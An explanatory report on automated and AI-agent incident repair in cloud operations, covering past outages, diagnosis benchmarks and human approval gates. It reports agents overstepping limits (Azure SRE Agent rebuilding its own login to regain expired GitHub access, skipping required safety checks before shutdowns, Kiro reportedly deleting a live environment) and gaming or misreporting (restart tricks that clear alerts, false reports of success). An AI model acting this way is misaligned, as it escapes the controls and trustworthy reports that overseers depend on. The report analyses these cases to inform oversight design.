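These errors began at 5:30 a.m. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, and at 9:36 engineers switched off automatic failover, which returned all the healthy nodes to service and resolved the errors. AWS does not explain the gap of two hours and 44 minutes. The engineers presumably had to make sure the nodes were healthy before overriding a safety system that reported otherwise. They switched failover back on at 2:09 p.m., soon after new virtual machines were starting normally again. For those four and a half hours, AWS accepted the risk that a real zone failure would need a manual response.

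Other automatic repairs made things worse that day. Redshift, AWS's data-warehouse service, replaces a machine if its credentials expire without renewal. Since no new machines were available, the replacements could not finish, and the affected clusters could not answer queries. Engineers acted at 6:45 a.m. to stop this backlog from growing, but operators did not restore the last clusters until 4:05 the next morning. AWS's support site failed over to another region as planned, but a system that supplied account data then returned invalid answers. The site could bypass that system only if it failed to answer, so the invalid answers locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

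AWS disabled the DNS Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protection against incorrect plans. It also announced a new test of the lease system's recovery and a limit on incoming network updates that tightens as the queue grows. For its load balancers, it announced a cap on how much capacity one of them may remove when failed health checks cause a failover. AWS did not publish the size of this cap, but the capacity formula shows how to choose one:

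largest safe removal = 1 − (current load ÷ highest acceptable load)

If the servers were at 60% load and the highest acceptable load were 80%, the load balancer could remove at most 25% of them. This cap applies whether the health checks are right or wrong. If half the servers really had failed, the load balancer could remove only half of the failed ones, and a third of the servers still receiving traffic would be dead.

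### Facebook's outage of September 2010

Automatic repair of configuration values took Facebook offline for about two and a half hours in September 2010. Facebook (2010) called it its worst outage in more than four years. Facebook's programs kept copies of these values in a cache, and a program that found an invalid copy fetched a fresh one from a permanent store. This worked as long as the permanent copy was valid. That day, Facebook changed a permanent copy to a value that the programs treated as invalid. All of them tried to correct it at once, overwhelming the databases with hundreds of thousands of queries a second.

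The programs also treated a database error as another invalid value and deleted the cached copy, which led to more queries, so the loop continued after engineers corrected the original value. To stop it, the engineers cut off all traffic to the databases, which meant turning off the whole site, and then let users back gradually. Afterwards they switched off the correction system and started looking for a new design.

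In both outages, software made a repair based on a wrong premise. Facebook's programs relied on a permanent copy that was itself bad, and AWS's Enactor relied on an outdated check. The recovery attempts then created so much work that the outages continued after engineers had fixed the original fault. People ended both outages by reducing the load and switching off part of the automation. Fixed rules were enough to cause these outages without an AI agent. An agent that restarts servers or moves traffic would face the same capacity limits.

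### How often automatic repair works

Most automatic repairs attract no attention because they succeed. The available figures come largely from the companies that run the systems. In Facebook's data centres in April 2018, software repaired 99.7% of failures in the switches that connect a rack of servers, 99.5% in the next layer of switches, and only 75% in core devices, which carry traffic between data centres, according to *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019). The repairs were simple, such as restarting a device or restoring its storage, and if they failed the software opened a ticket for a person.

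*SIGMA* (2025) reports on a cluster of about 2,000 processors for training AI models. The share of hardware failures that the system resolved without a person rose from 43% in March 2025 to 98% in July, and the average recovery time fell from two and a half hours to about ten minutes. The 43% figure is hard to interpret because the paper also describes recovery in March as entirely manual.

AI agents have produced similar figures. Malik (2026), in *From Reactive to Autonomous*, reports on agents in Microsoft's Azure network, which had about 3,000 incidents a day. The agents resolved 96.6% of "qualified" incidents, those in categories Microsoft had opened to them, without a person. They caused no incident in the two most serious classes. The number of open categories grew from 12 to 47 in six months. The 96.6% figure does not measure the share of all incidents that the agents handled. *Autonomous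 Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which appears to describe the same system, adds that in fewer than 5% of cases the agents repaired something that needed no repair, and that customers never noticed these repairs. If so, false triggers usually do no visible harm when limits are in place.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that in a cluster of 504 processors used for AI training, automatic retries restored the work in only 4 of 21 recoveries. People handled the other 17. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic recovery and 3.3 hours with manual recovery, which took up to 53 hours when a failure happened at night or on a weekend. The comparison is weak because only four recoveries were automatic, and those may have involved easier faults.

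Success rates count every repair equally, but a few very large failures cause most of the damage. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes the consultant Roman Siewko, who calculated shortly after the October outage that AWS's availability had been 99.84% over one year and 99.95% over five. The 0.16% of the year when AWS was unavailable is about 14 hours, roughly the length of that outage.

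Suppose automation at the shop fixes 100 faults a month, and each repair saves fifteen minutes at a burn rate of 14.4, or 0.5% of a month's error budget. The repairs then save half the budget each month. A full outage of 14.5 hours would use about 20 months' budgets, as much as the automation saves in 40 months. On these numbers, the shop benefits if the automation causes such an outage less than once every 40 months. Microsoft's agents had been acting on their own for less than a year when Malik reported no serious incidents, which is too short to rule out a failure that rare.

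## How well AI agents choose the repair

A correct alarm shows only that the level of service is falling. An AI agent still has to work out why and choose an action that fixes the cause.

When the checkout release mishandles one brand of card and 1.44% of payments are failing, an agent might consider three explanations: the new version is faulty, the bank that processes the payments is having trouble, or the servers are overloaded. It can test these against the telemetry because each would produce a different pattern of failures. If the new version is faulty, servers still running the old one should show hardly any failures. Trouble at the bank would affect both versions equally, and overload would affect every brand of card.

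The agent must then turn "roll back the checkout" into a command that specifies the program, the version to restore and the servers to change. Choosing the version can be difficult. Google warns that when engineers release dozens of changes in quick succession, going back to the last version known to work may also remove bug fixes and security patches added since. Switching off only the faulty feature would avoid this, if the engineers had built a switch for it.

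An agent has to check whether its repair worked. If the alert is still active after a set wait, Google's AI Operator investigates again and picks a different repair. If it cannot find a cause, it passes the incident to an engineer along with everything it has found.

### Correlation and cause

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk InfoQ published in August 2026, Alex Palcuie describes using Claude during incidents at Anthropic, Claude's developer. Palcuie, whose job is to keep Claude available to customers, says it gathers evidence faster than any person can but often gets the cause wrong.

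One New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked Claude to look into a rise in server errors. Claude quickly traced them to the code that processes images. It found that the failing requests it checked each contained exactly 22 images, and that about 200 accounts were sending such requests. Those accounts belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 with the same e-mail pattern, most of them still unused. Claude concluded it was fraud, whereas Palcuie would have filed it as an ordinary bug.

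Claude did worse on a type of failure that Anthropic sees quite often. The servers that run Claude process each prompt once and keep the intermediate results in a cache, so that they don't have to repeat the work for every word of the answer. If the cache is lost, the servers must reprocess many prompts at once and run short of computing power. On the graphs, requests roughly double just as the errors appear, and later both fall together. Each time, Claude concluded that demand had risen and recommended adding servers. Palcuie does not explain the doubling, but programs resending their failed requests would produce it. In that case the extra requests are a result of the failure, and the proper repair is to restore the cache.

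Palcuie corrected Claude six or seven times for mistaking correlation for cause. A note in its standing instructions helped with lost caches but not with the many other situations where it makes this mistake. Palcuie also worries that a new colleague would readily accept the capacity explanation because it fits the graph.

The order of events doesn't always show which one caused the failure. If a monitor takes one reading a minute and a lost cache sets off a wave of retries within ten seconds, both changes appear in the same reading. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, describe this problem in a set of recorded failures with readings 60 seconds apart. They had instructed their agent to prefer the anomaly that started first. When they deleted that instruction, the agent solved a net eight more cases, though the difference could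 be chance.

Engineers can sometimes test a diagnosis by acting on it. Palcuie suggests that if rollbacks are easy, engineers should roll back a suspect release and see whether the errors fall. This is a reasonable test if the rollback does no harm when the guess is wrong. Adding servers would be a poor test of the capacity explanation, because extra computing power could reduce the errors, and so seem to confirm that explanation, even if a lost cache had caused them.

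### Benchmark scores

Researchers measure diagnosis with benchmarks, which are collections of failures with known causes. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) has 335 failures from three companies' software systems. The agent gets half an hour of telemetry and must name the faulty component, the reason for the failure, its start time, or some combination of these. It earns full credit only if every requested item is right. In January 2025 the best score was 11.3%. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reached 40.6% with one model and 43.9% with another.

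IBM researchers' *ITBench* originally had 102 scenarios, and agents resolved 11.4% of those about reliability. *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) is a version with 59 recorded incidents, in which the agent must list the components that caused the failure. GPT-5.6 Sol led its leaderboard, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, in late November 2026. AIOpsLab has separate tasks for detecting, locating, explaining and repairing a failure. The best result below comes from *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) has 90 problems in which the agent must both diagnose and repair a running system.

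| Benchmark | Task | Earlier best | Recent best |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | Name the cause from recorded telemetry | 11.3% (January 2025) | 43.9% (September 2026) |
| ITBench-AA | List all the faulty components from a recorded incident | 47% (May 2026) | 56.2% (November 2026) |
| AIOpsLab | Detect, locate, explain or repair a staged failure | 41.9% | 66.3%, best of five attempts (March 2026) |
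| SREGym | Diagnose and repair a staged failure | none | 60.7% (May 2026) |

The percentages are not comparable because the scoring differs so much. On ITBench-AA, an agent that misses any real cause gets zero. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its listed components that are real causes. If an incident has two causes, an agent that names both and two other components scores 50%, while one that names only one cause scores 0%. Longer investigations did not help much in the May results. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored 46%. Artificial Analysis found that models that investigated too long tended to add symptoms to their lists of causes.

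In the AIOpsLab figure, a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of tasks by this measure, but a company with a broken checkout needs the first attempt to work. On single attempts at 63 of the 86 tasks, a small model that Yang and colleagues had trained for the purpose solved 42.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 41.3%.

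SREGym is closer to real operations: Clark and colleagues break an application on purpose and let the agent investigate while the application runs. The best agent, Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly diagnosed and repaired 60.7% of the failures. When the researchers added minor, unrelated disturbances, such as programs that crash and recover by themselves, its score fell to 53.7%. All the agents they tested kept pursuing the first plausible anomaly they found. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real cause but ignored it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was pursuing.

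Claude Code did much worse on 13 problems of kinds that older benchmarks lack, solving 28.2% of them. Surprisingly, it solved 48.7% with the disturbances added, which shows that a figure from only 13 problems is not very reliable. In one of these problems, a disk intermittently failed to return data. Both agents whose runs the researchers describe blamed the application, and neither proposed checking the disk. In the metastable failures, the agents usually found the trigger in the application, but none identified both components that kept the overload going. The models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

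### What the agent needs to know beforehand

Most of the progress on OpenRCA seems to have come from giving the model better material to reason about. Wang and colleagues use ordinary software to scan the telemetry for anomalies and summarise each one on an "evidence card". The model reads only the cards, not the raw data, so it cannot invent readings. Their system also processes a small fraction of the text that earlier agents did. The system still gets more than half of the cases wrong, and the researchers found that the main difficulty was judging evidence already on the cards.

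Agents solve many more cases when they have knowledge of the particular system. Gopal and Krishnan report the scores of another agent, RCAFlow, with and without a file of rules about how faults appear in these systems. Across all 335 cases, the scores work out at 39% with the file and 12% without it, which is roughly where OpenRCA started. In their own experiment, Gopal and Krishnan derived rules from the agent's past cases on one installation, using the correct answers, and tried them on a sister installation. With the rules, the agent solved 28 of 78 cases, up from 11.

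An agent will therefore probably do considerably worse in its first week than after engineers have written down how their services tend to fail. Some of that knowledge is hard to write down. Palcuie mentions the reasons nobody ever tested a backup database, which Claude cannot find in the telemetry.

Published rankings are a weak guide. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) examines benchmarks covering 11 subsystems and warns that the method with the best overall score need not be the best for a particular subsystem. OpenRCA also makes the task easier than it would be at a real company, because every agent receives the correct half-hour of telemetry. An agent on duty may have to work out whether there is a problem and when it started.

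### Right repairs after wrong diagnoses

An agent can fix a failure that it has misunderstood. Clark and colleagues recorded the diagnosis before the repair, so their figures show how often this happened. For Claude Code without added disturbances:

correct diagnosis, then successful repair: 72.6% × 83.6% = 60.7% of runs

wrong diagnosis, then successful repair: 27.4% × 54.1% = 14.8% of runs

About a fifth of its successful repairs therefore followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes an agent applied the usual remedy for a symptom without identifying the cause. In other cases it detected that the failure persisted and tried something else. Stratus, an agent designed for this kind of work, averaged 1.9 repair attempts after a correct diagnosis and 3.8 after a wrong one. Extra attempts do little harm in a test environment, but on the shop's checkout each one changes a service that customers are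 using, and a failed attempt may make the next diagnosis harder.

Correct diagnoses can also rest on bad reasoning. According to *DataTrace* (2026), the OpenRCA 2.0 researchers found that many correct identifications had no proper basis in the evidence. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a University of Waterloo study, tested six models on 48,000 simulated failures and sorted their reasoning mistakes into 16 kinds. The university's *Software engineering researchers win ACM SIGSOFT Distinguished Paper Award at FORGE 2026* (2026) adds that the models often produced plausible diagnoses from flawed reasoning, and that accuracy fell as agent arrangements became more complex.

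Agents can also misjudge whether a repair worked. Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* describes a classification of agent failures that researchers applied to 310 ITBench runs. One category is incorrect verification, in which an agent wrongly reports success.

### Figures from companies

Google has the best-designed evidence from real operations. During an incident, its software suggests one probable cause to the on-call engineer, with steps for checking it. Google found in an A/B test that these suggestions cut the mean time to mitigation, the average time until the harm to users stops, by 10%. The engineers still chose the repair, so the figure measures how useful the suggestions were to them.

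Google does not publish the number of incidents, the margin of error or the share of suggestions that were right. An average can hide a lot of wrong ones. Suppose incidents normally take 60 minutes, a correct suggestion saves 30 minutes, and a wrong one costs 20. A 10% cut is six minutes, and the suggestions would need to be right only 52% of the time to achieve it:

0.52 × 30 − 0.48 × 20 = 6 minutes

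Google reports a larger cut, of roughly 44%, from Investigation Dashboards, which collect the evidence relevant to an incident on one screen. The figure applies to "supported incidents", and Google does not say what share of all incidents these are or what it compared them with. Product teams have written more than a hundred automated checks for the dashboards, so the supported incidents may well be the more familiar ones. Google also says that machine learning increased the number of findings by 195%. The increase is useful only if most of the additional findings matter, since an engineer has to read them all.

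The Microsoft figures are for agents that make the repair themselves. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* reports that they resolved over 90% of well-understood network failures without a person, taking minutes rather than the hours people had needed. It does not give the number of incidents, the exact period or the share of incidents that counted as well understood. If that share were half, these repairs would cover only about 45% of all incidents. It is also unclear whether the human times come from equally simple failures.

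The paper's figure of under 5% for unnecessary repairs covers only cases where nothing needed fixing. The false-positive rate in its rules for how much freedom an agent gets also includes incorrect actions, but the paper does not publish a figure for those, so nobody outside Microsoft can tell how often an agent applied the wrong repair to a real fault.

The 90% figure is compatible with benchmark scores of 40% to 60% because Microsoft's agents work under narrower conditions. They follow playbooks based on how its engineers fixed earlier failures, and they act alone only on kinds of failure Microsoft has approved. The benchmarks include unfamiliar failures, often in systems for which the agent has no playbook. *Claude on call*, an early account from Anthropic, also comes from a relatively contained setting. In it, an engineer describes asking Claude why about 44 software tests had stopped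 running. Claude found that they had disappeared when a feature switch came on that morning. A mistake there might delay a release but would be unlikely to take a payment system offline.

### How Google scores its agents

Google tests its agents every night on a changing set of recent incidents, each with a reference answer that records the right repair. Human experts have verified the most reliable answers, which Google calls Gold. Software produces the Silver and Bronze answers. Silver answers must reach a minimum quality when Google calibrates them against Gold, and Bronze answers come from rules of thumb.

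The agent's final action must match the reference exactly. If the right repair was to restore a particular version of a particular program, an agent gets no credit for proposing "a rollback" or for picking the wrong version. Google calculates precision and recall from these results. Separately, an AI model grades the agent's reasoning and choice of tools against expert investigations. When an agent fails, this model can also write a critique and file a plan for improving the agent.

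Errors in the reference answers distort an agent's score. If an agent chooses the right repair in 95 of 100 incidents, but 10% of the reference answers are wrong for unrelated reasons, it will match only about 86 of the reference answers. If the agent has learned from the same faulty records, its score could instead be too high. To correct for these errors, Google regularly selects a varied sample of incidents for experts to review.

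It collects many of the Gold answers during ordinary work. When an engineer reports that an incident is under control, the software suggests which repair ended it, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. This saves a lot of labour, but a tired engineer may accept a suggestion that is almost right.

Exact matching also penalises good alternatives. If the engineer rolled the checkout back and the agent would have switched off the faulty feature, the agent scores zero even though either repair would have let customers pay. Clark and colleagues often saw strict matching reject correct diagnoses, so in SREGym an AI model answers nine yes-or-no questions about each diagnosis. Its verdicts agreed with a human expert's in 95% of 100 sampled cases. To score repairs, SREGym checks whether the running system has recovered. Google cannot rerun a past incident to try a different repair,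 so its scores may be too low, which is the safer error when a company is deciding whether an agent can act without approval.

The number of verified cases limits what a good score can prove. If an agent makes no mistakes in 300 representative incidents, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (3 ÷ 300) at the 95% confidence level. At 1,000 repairs a month, that would be about ten wrong repairs. Google says AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but it has not published the agent's scores or the number of Gold answers they are based on.

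### Clearing the alert without fixing the fault

Some benchmarks give an agent credit for clearing an alert even if the service is still faulty. Clark and colleagues note that a program that just keeps restarting things can pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench this way. In ITBench and AIOpsLab, an agent could also find the programs that cause the staged failures and switch them off. SREGym hides those programs and tests the service itself.

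The restart trick closely resembles what could happen in a real breach, since frequent restarts might keep a checkout with a memory leak within its objective for months. Agents also restart programs often. In SREGym, the type of command that restarts programs made up 29% to 40% of the changes by Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A restart is often a sensible repair, so these figures do not show that the agents were trying to cheat. At a real company, the nearest equivalent to switching off the cause of a staged failure would be silencing a monitor or raising an alarm's threshold.

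These examples show that shortcuts exist, but not whether an agent would break an explicit rule to take one. Testing that requires an experiment in which the rule and the objective conflict. Researchers could give an agent a 99.9% objective, forbid it to change the alarm, and make the proper repair too slow to meet the objective. An agent that respected the rule would leave the alarm alone and report that it would miss the objective.

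## Where human approval is required

An AI agent that often picks the wrong repair can still be useful if a person checks its choice before anything changes. An approval gate is a point where the system must stop until someone with authority accepts or rejects its proposal. Each gate delays the response, and its placement affects which mistakes the reviewer can catch.

### Five places for a gate

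Suppose an agent wants to roll back the shop's faulty checkout. The shop could require approval before the agent gets access to the deployment tool, before it adopts the plan, before each command, or before it extends the rollback from one server to the rest. The shop could also let the agent proceed without approval, and an engineer could review the result the next morning.

Requiring approval before an agent gets access to a system prevents whole classes of mistakes, since an agent without access to the customer database cannot damage it. According to Microsoft, when Azure SRE Agent lacks permission for a command, the engineer sees a "Grant permissions" button instead of the usual "Approve action". If an administrator clicks it, the agent can rerun the command with the administrator's credentials. But an agent with access to the deployment tool can still restore the wrong version.

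Requiring approval of the repair plan before it is carried out lets an engineer compare it with the diagnosis and object if they don't fit. However, the agent may depart from the approved plan. In an August 2026 account of running Azure SRE Agent in production for a year, Microsoft warns that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one incident and replan between any two of them. If people approve only the plan, nobody checks what the agent does afterward. AWS has published a design in which a finished repair plan automatically starts Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, in a mode that doesn't prompt the user. The design approves Kiro's tools for writing files and running commands in advance, so Kiro doesn't need a person's approval for any individual command.

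An engineer who must approve each change can catch a wrong command in a sound plan, such as a rollback to last month's version. Microsoft objects that the engineer is then still operating the system "one click at a time". Separate approvals can also hide the combined effect of the changes, because an engineer may approve five requests in an hour, each to remove one of ten servers, without ever seeing a request to remove half of them.

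Requiring approval between a small trial and the wider rollout lets the engineer judge results instead of predictions. For example, the agent rolls back one of ten checkout servers, and the engineer compares its error rate with the other nine before approving the rest. If the diagnosis was wrong, the needless rollback affected only about a tenth of the payments. This doesn't work for actions the agent can't try in part, such as deleting a database, and a short trial would miss a memory leak that takes hours to show.

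Reviewing an action afterward can only prevent the agent from repeating it. This may be enough for an unnecessary restart, which causes a minute of downtime, but it doesn't help a customer whose data the agent has deleted.

### Autonomy levels

Companies combine these gates into autonomy levels, which define how much an agent may do without a person. Google defines five levels by whether people or software investigate, approve an action, carry it out and direct a multi-step response. The Microsoft network system in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* also has five levels, but the same level number can mean something quite different in the two systems.

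| Level | Google | Microsoft's network system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People investigate, approve and act | The agent suggests, and a person acts |
| 1 | Software investigates; people approve and act | The agent acts after a person approves |
| 2 | Software acts after a person approves | The agent acts, and a person reviews afterwards |
| 3 | Software approves and acts in defined situations | The agent acts without people in approved categories |
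| 4 | Software also manages complex incidents from start to finish | The agent can also refine its own procedures |

At level 2, Google's engineers can stop a bad repair, while Microsoft's engineers find out about it afterwards. A company requesting a "level 2" agent should therefore ask the supplier when a person gets to decide.

Google's AI Operator works at level 2 for critical operations and at level 3 for minor incidents. Google describes level 2 as either a short-lived stage for building trust or a fallback when a safety check fails. Actus, the system that carries out the actions, automatically lowers a level 3 request to level 2 and sends it to an engineer if the risk score is high or production looks abnormal. This involves people where the software is least reliable, but it also means they mostly see difficult requests, probably when they are already busy with an outage.

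Azure SRE Agent has modes instead of numbered levels. In ReadOnly mode, it investigates and advises but never acts. In Review mode, it proposes a change and waits for approval, and in Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it. According to Microsoft's 2025 preview documentation, the agent sometimes received "contributor" access even in ReadOnly mode. That access normally allows changes, but the agent needed it to see configuration data.

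In Review mode, the agent asks for approval before operations on Azure infrastructure, but it can send e-mails, post to a team's chat and query outside data sources without asking, according to Microsoft. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes how customers can restrict these actions with rules that allow a tool, deny it or require the agent to ask first. Only an administrator can approve a change. In Microsoft's example, a junior engineer without that role asks for a repair, and the agent drafts a plan and sends it to someone who can approve it.

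The default settings have also changed. In March 2026, incident response plans started in Review mode and could not exceed the agent-wide setting, according to Microsoft's documentation. By June, according to Microsoft, plans started in Autonomous mode, and the agent-wide setting applied only to plans without their own mode. A customer who accepted the defaults would have had a human approval step in March but not in June.

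Microsoft advises customers to begin in Review mode, watch for two to four weeks, and switch an alarm to Autonomous once they notice they always approve the agent's proposals for it. An alarm that goes off twice a week could produce only eight proposals in four weeks, and an agent that is wrong 31% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting eight right in a row. The advice also assumes that people read the proposals, since a team that approves everything without looking would meet the same condition.

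### Promotion and demotion

Microsoft's network system has a more demanding procedure. To move up a level, an agent must stay within set limits for a minimum period on every one of five measures:

- the share of incidents it resolves correctly without a person
- the average time to a verified repair
- the share of its actions that were unnecessary or incorrect
- how often the system has to roll its actions back
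- how often people override its decisions

Demotion works separately for each category of incident. Suppose the agent may restart stuck switches without approval but needs approval to reroute traffic. If too many restarts fail within a set time, the system moves the agent down a level for restarts only. If failures rise across all categories, the system can limit the agent to giving advice in all of them. Repeated human overrides trigger a review, which may also lead to demotion.

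Separate categories are important because an overall failure rate can hide a dangerous category. If the agent handles 900 restarts with a 1% failure rate and 100 reroutings with a 20% failure rate, the overall failure rate is only 2.9%.

The override rate is the hardest of these measures to interpret. A low rate can mean that the agent is right, that reviewers miss its mistakes, or that they are too busy to object. Once the agent acts without human approval, people have few chances to override it, so the rate will probably fall whether or not the agent has improved. Failures and rollbacks are better evidence then, though they include only the mistakes that the system's own checks detect. Microsoft has not published the limits it uses.

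A company also has to decide who may change the approval gates. In *From Assistance to Agency*, Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) distinguish an agent's authority to make a local repair from its authority to change approval gates, deployment policies or rollback thresholds. They looked at research prototypes and commercial products for building and releasing software, and found none that let an agent change those controls without human approval. They worry that companies will extend an agent's authority in small steps that each seem reasonable, until people no longer control releases in practice.

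Some products enforce this boundary in software. Kiro, for example, always blocks its agent from writing to the files that hold the agent's permissions. Microsoft saw the need for such protection in an early test, when Azure SRE Agent's temporary access to GitHub expired. The agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new credentials for later use. A person had approved the access, but through a login procedure that the agent had built itself. Microsoft has since moved the login system to where the agent can't read or change it.

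### Sorting actions by risk

Requiring approval for every action would waste most of the reviewers' time, because agents mostly read data. The Kiro team at Amazon runs an agent that investigates alarms about the AI models behind its product. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. The team can require approval for the other 3.1%, which could change something. In one case, the agent posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after a 2:33 a.m. alarm, and the engineer on call only had to read it and decide what to do next.

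The 96.9% is a share of the calls made by a diagnostic agent. An agent that carries out repairs would presumably have a higher share of writes. Somarouthu calls the reads safe and reversible, which is reasonable for a team that gives its agent read-only accounts, but reads can do harm in other setups. Azure SRE Agent once had no tool for interpreting a screenshot, so it uploaded the image to a free, public text-recognition service. The image was a test, but it could have contained customer data. According to Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, the company announced a preview in November 2026 of a troubleshooting agent in its Azure Container Apps portal that asks for approval before it reads anything.

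Among write actions, the most useful distinction is whether the company can undo them. Microsoft's network system sorts actions into read-only actions, low-risk changes, high-risk changes and destructive changes. Azure SRE Agent blocks deletions, so a tired engineer doesn't have to judge one at night. Even a reversible action can be fully undone only for a limited time. The shop can restore the new version of its checkout in minutes, but it cannot recover the sales it lost in between.

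The scope of an action determines how much goes wrong if the agent is mistaken. Restarting one of ten checkout servers affects a tenth of the capacity, whereas changing a setting that all ten share affects every customer. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the services and people an action can affect. The network system estimates the blast radius beforehand by checking which customers depend on a device, whether there is enough spare equipment, and whether other work in progress could add to the damage. If the estimate exceeds a set limit, the system blocks the action and passes it to a person.

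The same command can also be safe at one time and dangerous at another. Google checks the time of day, the remaining error budget, and whether any releases or other incidents are in progress. For example, if the shop runs in three equal zones, the agent can safely move all traffic out of one when each is at 40% load, but doing so during a sale, when each is at 80%, would overload the other two.

Microsoft argues that the strength of the evidence should also help determine whether an action needs approval. It had instructed Azure SRE Agent to shut down certain virtual machines only after five safety checks. On one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent should have stopped, but it went ahead after recalling an earlier case in which the shutdown had been safe. It had the authority to shut down machines, and it used a route that the approval policy did not cover. Microsoft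 is now building a separate guard that will score each action by what it does, what it affects, and how current and well supported the evidence is. Low-risk actions will go through, and the rest will wait for human approval. The company describes this as the least settled part of its design.

### When a gate is worth the wait

A simple rule compares the harm a gate prevents with the cost of waiting. A gate pays if:

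q × r × H > D × T

Here q is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, r is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, H is the harm a wrong action does, D is the cost of the outage per minute, and T is the wait in minutes. The figures below are illustrative. In every row, reviewers catch 70% of wrong actions and a wrong action costs $200,000.

| Situation | q | D | T | Harm prevented | Cost of waiting | Does the gate pay? |
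|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full outage, fairly unreliable agent | 5% | $500 | 10 | $7,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Full outage, reliable agent | 1% | $500 | 10 | $1,400 | $5,000 | No |
| Full outage, engineer asleep | 5% | $500 | 30 | $7,000 | $15,000 | No |
| 1.44% of payments failing, reliable agent | 1% | $7.20 | 10 | $1,400 | $72 | Yes |

In the last row, each minute costs only 1.44% of $500, so review pays even with a reliable agent.

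For a full outage with a ten-minute wait, the break-even point is 5,000 ÷ 140,000, or about 3.6%. The shop only needs to know whether q is above or below that figure. About 84 representative incidents without a mistake would show with 95% confidence that q is below it.

The rule omits the cost of rejecting correct repairs. If reviewers reject 5% of correct repairs and each rejection adds 20 minutes of outage, the expected cost is 0.95 × 0.05 × 20 × $500, or $475 per request. In the first row, the gate would then save $1,525 per request instead of $2,000. The rule also omits the reviewers' time and lost sleep, and it treats r as fixed, although people who receive more requests may check each one less carefully.

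A single figure for H can also mislead. An average harm of $200,000 could mean that every wrong action costs about that much, or that 99 in 100 cost nothing and the hundredth costs $20 million. The rule gives the same result in both cases, but a small company might not survive a $20 million loss. It would be sensible for such a company to keep a gate on an action with a small chance of ruining it, even if the average harm is too low to require one under the rule.

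Finally, the rule works only if each minute of waiting does the same harm. An overload made worse by retries can develop within seconds, too fast for anyone to review, so people can only decide beforehand what the software may do and within what limits.

### When nobody answers

T in the rule assumes that somebody answers. In Microsoft's invented example of a memory alarm at 3:47 a.m., the agent posts its proposal with Approve and Deny buttons while the engineer is asleep. Microsoft's guide to run modes gives no time limit for the answer. If the engineer wakes up eight hours later, and each minute costs $500 as before, the wait has cost $240,000, more than the $200,000 a wrong action would have cost.

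SailPoint's access management software first rejects any request for temporary access that matches a rule for automatic refusal, then grants any remaining request that matches a rule for automatic approval. All other requests stay pending until an administrator answers. This is safe for access that can wait until the morning, but it's poorly suited to a repair during an outage.

The system could instead treat silence as approval after ten minutes, but the company would then pay for the delay every time and get a review only when somebody is available. If half of the requests go unanswered, reviewers catch 35% of wrong actions instead of 70%. In the first row of the table, this reduces the harm prevented to $3,500, which is less than the $5,000 cost of waiting. If the company is willing to let an action proceed without review, it would do better to let it proceed immediately.

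It is better to pass an unanswered request to a second engineer after five minutes, and to a manager after another five. If each person has an independent 50% chance of answering within five minutes, the chance that nobody has answered after 15 minutes is 12.5%. Meanwhile, the agent can take a smaller step that the shop approved in advance, such as rolling back one server out of ten. If no one answers, the full action should stay blocked.

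When an approval comes late, the agent should rerun its checks before making the repair and ask again if the results have changed. An engineer who clicks "Approve" at 4:30 may be agreeing to a repair proposed for conditions at 3:47. By then, another engineer may have fixed the fault, or the load may have doubled. The October 2025 AWS outage began similarly, when software acted on an out-of-date check.

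### The Cost Explorer outage of December 2025

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one region in mainland China. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause.

Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, citing the same report, adds that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them, with the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

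Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said a role had the wrong settings, and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. It called the event extremely limited and said no customer had asked about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before acting.

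That last point is hard to reconcile with later documentation. As of May 2026, Kiro's default mode, Autopilot, carried out several steps without requiring approval for each one, though unrecognised commands still needed it. The default may have been different in December.

The two accounts conflict less than the argument suggests. The engineer's permissions were too broad, so the gate before access had failed. If the Financial Times is right, there was also no gate before the change, so the agent could use all of those permissions without a colleague seeing the plan. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand. But an engineer would probably hesitate before deleting a system that customers use, and Amazon doesn't explain why the agent chose to delete it.

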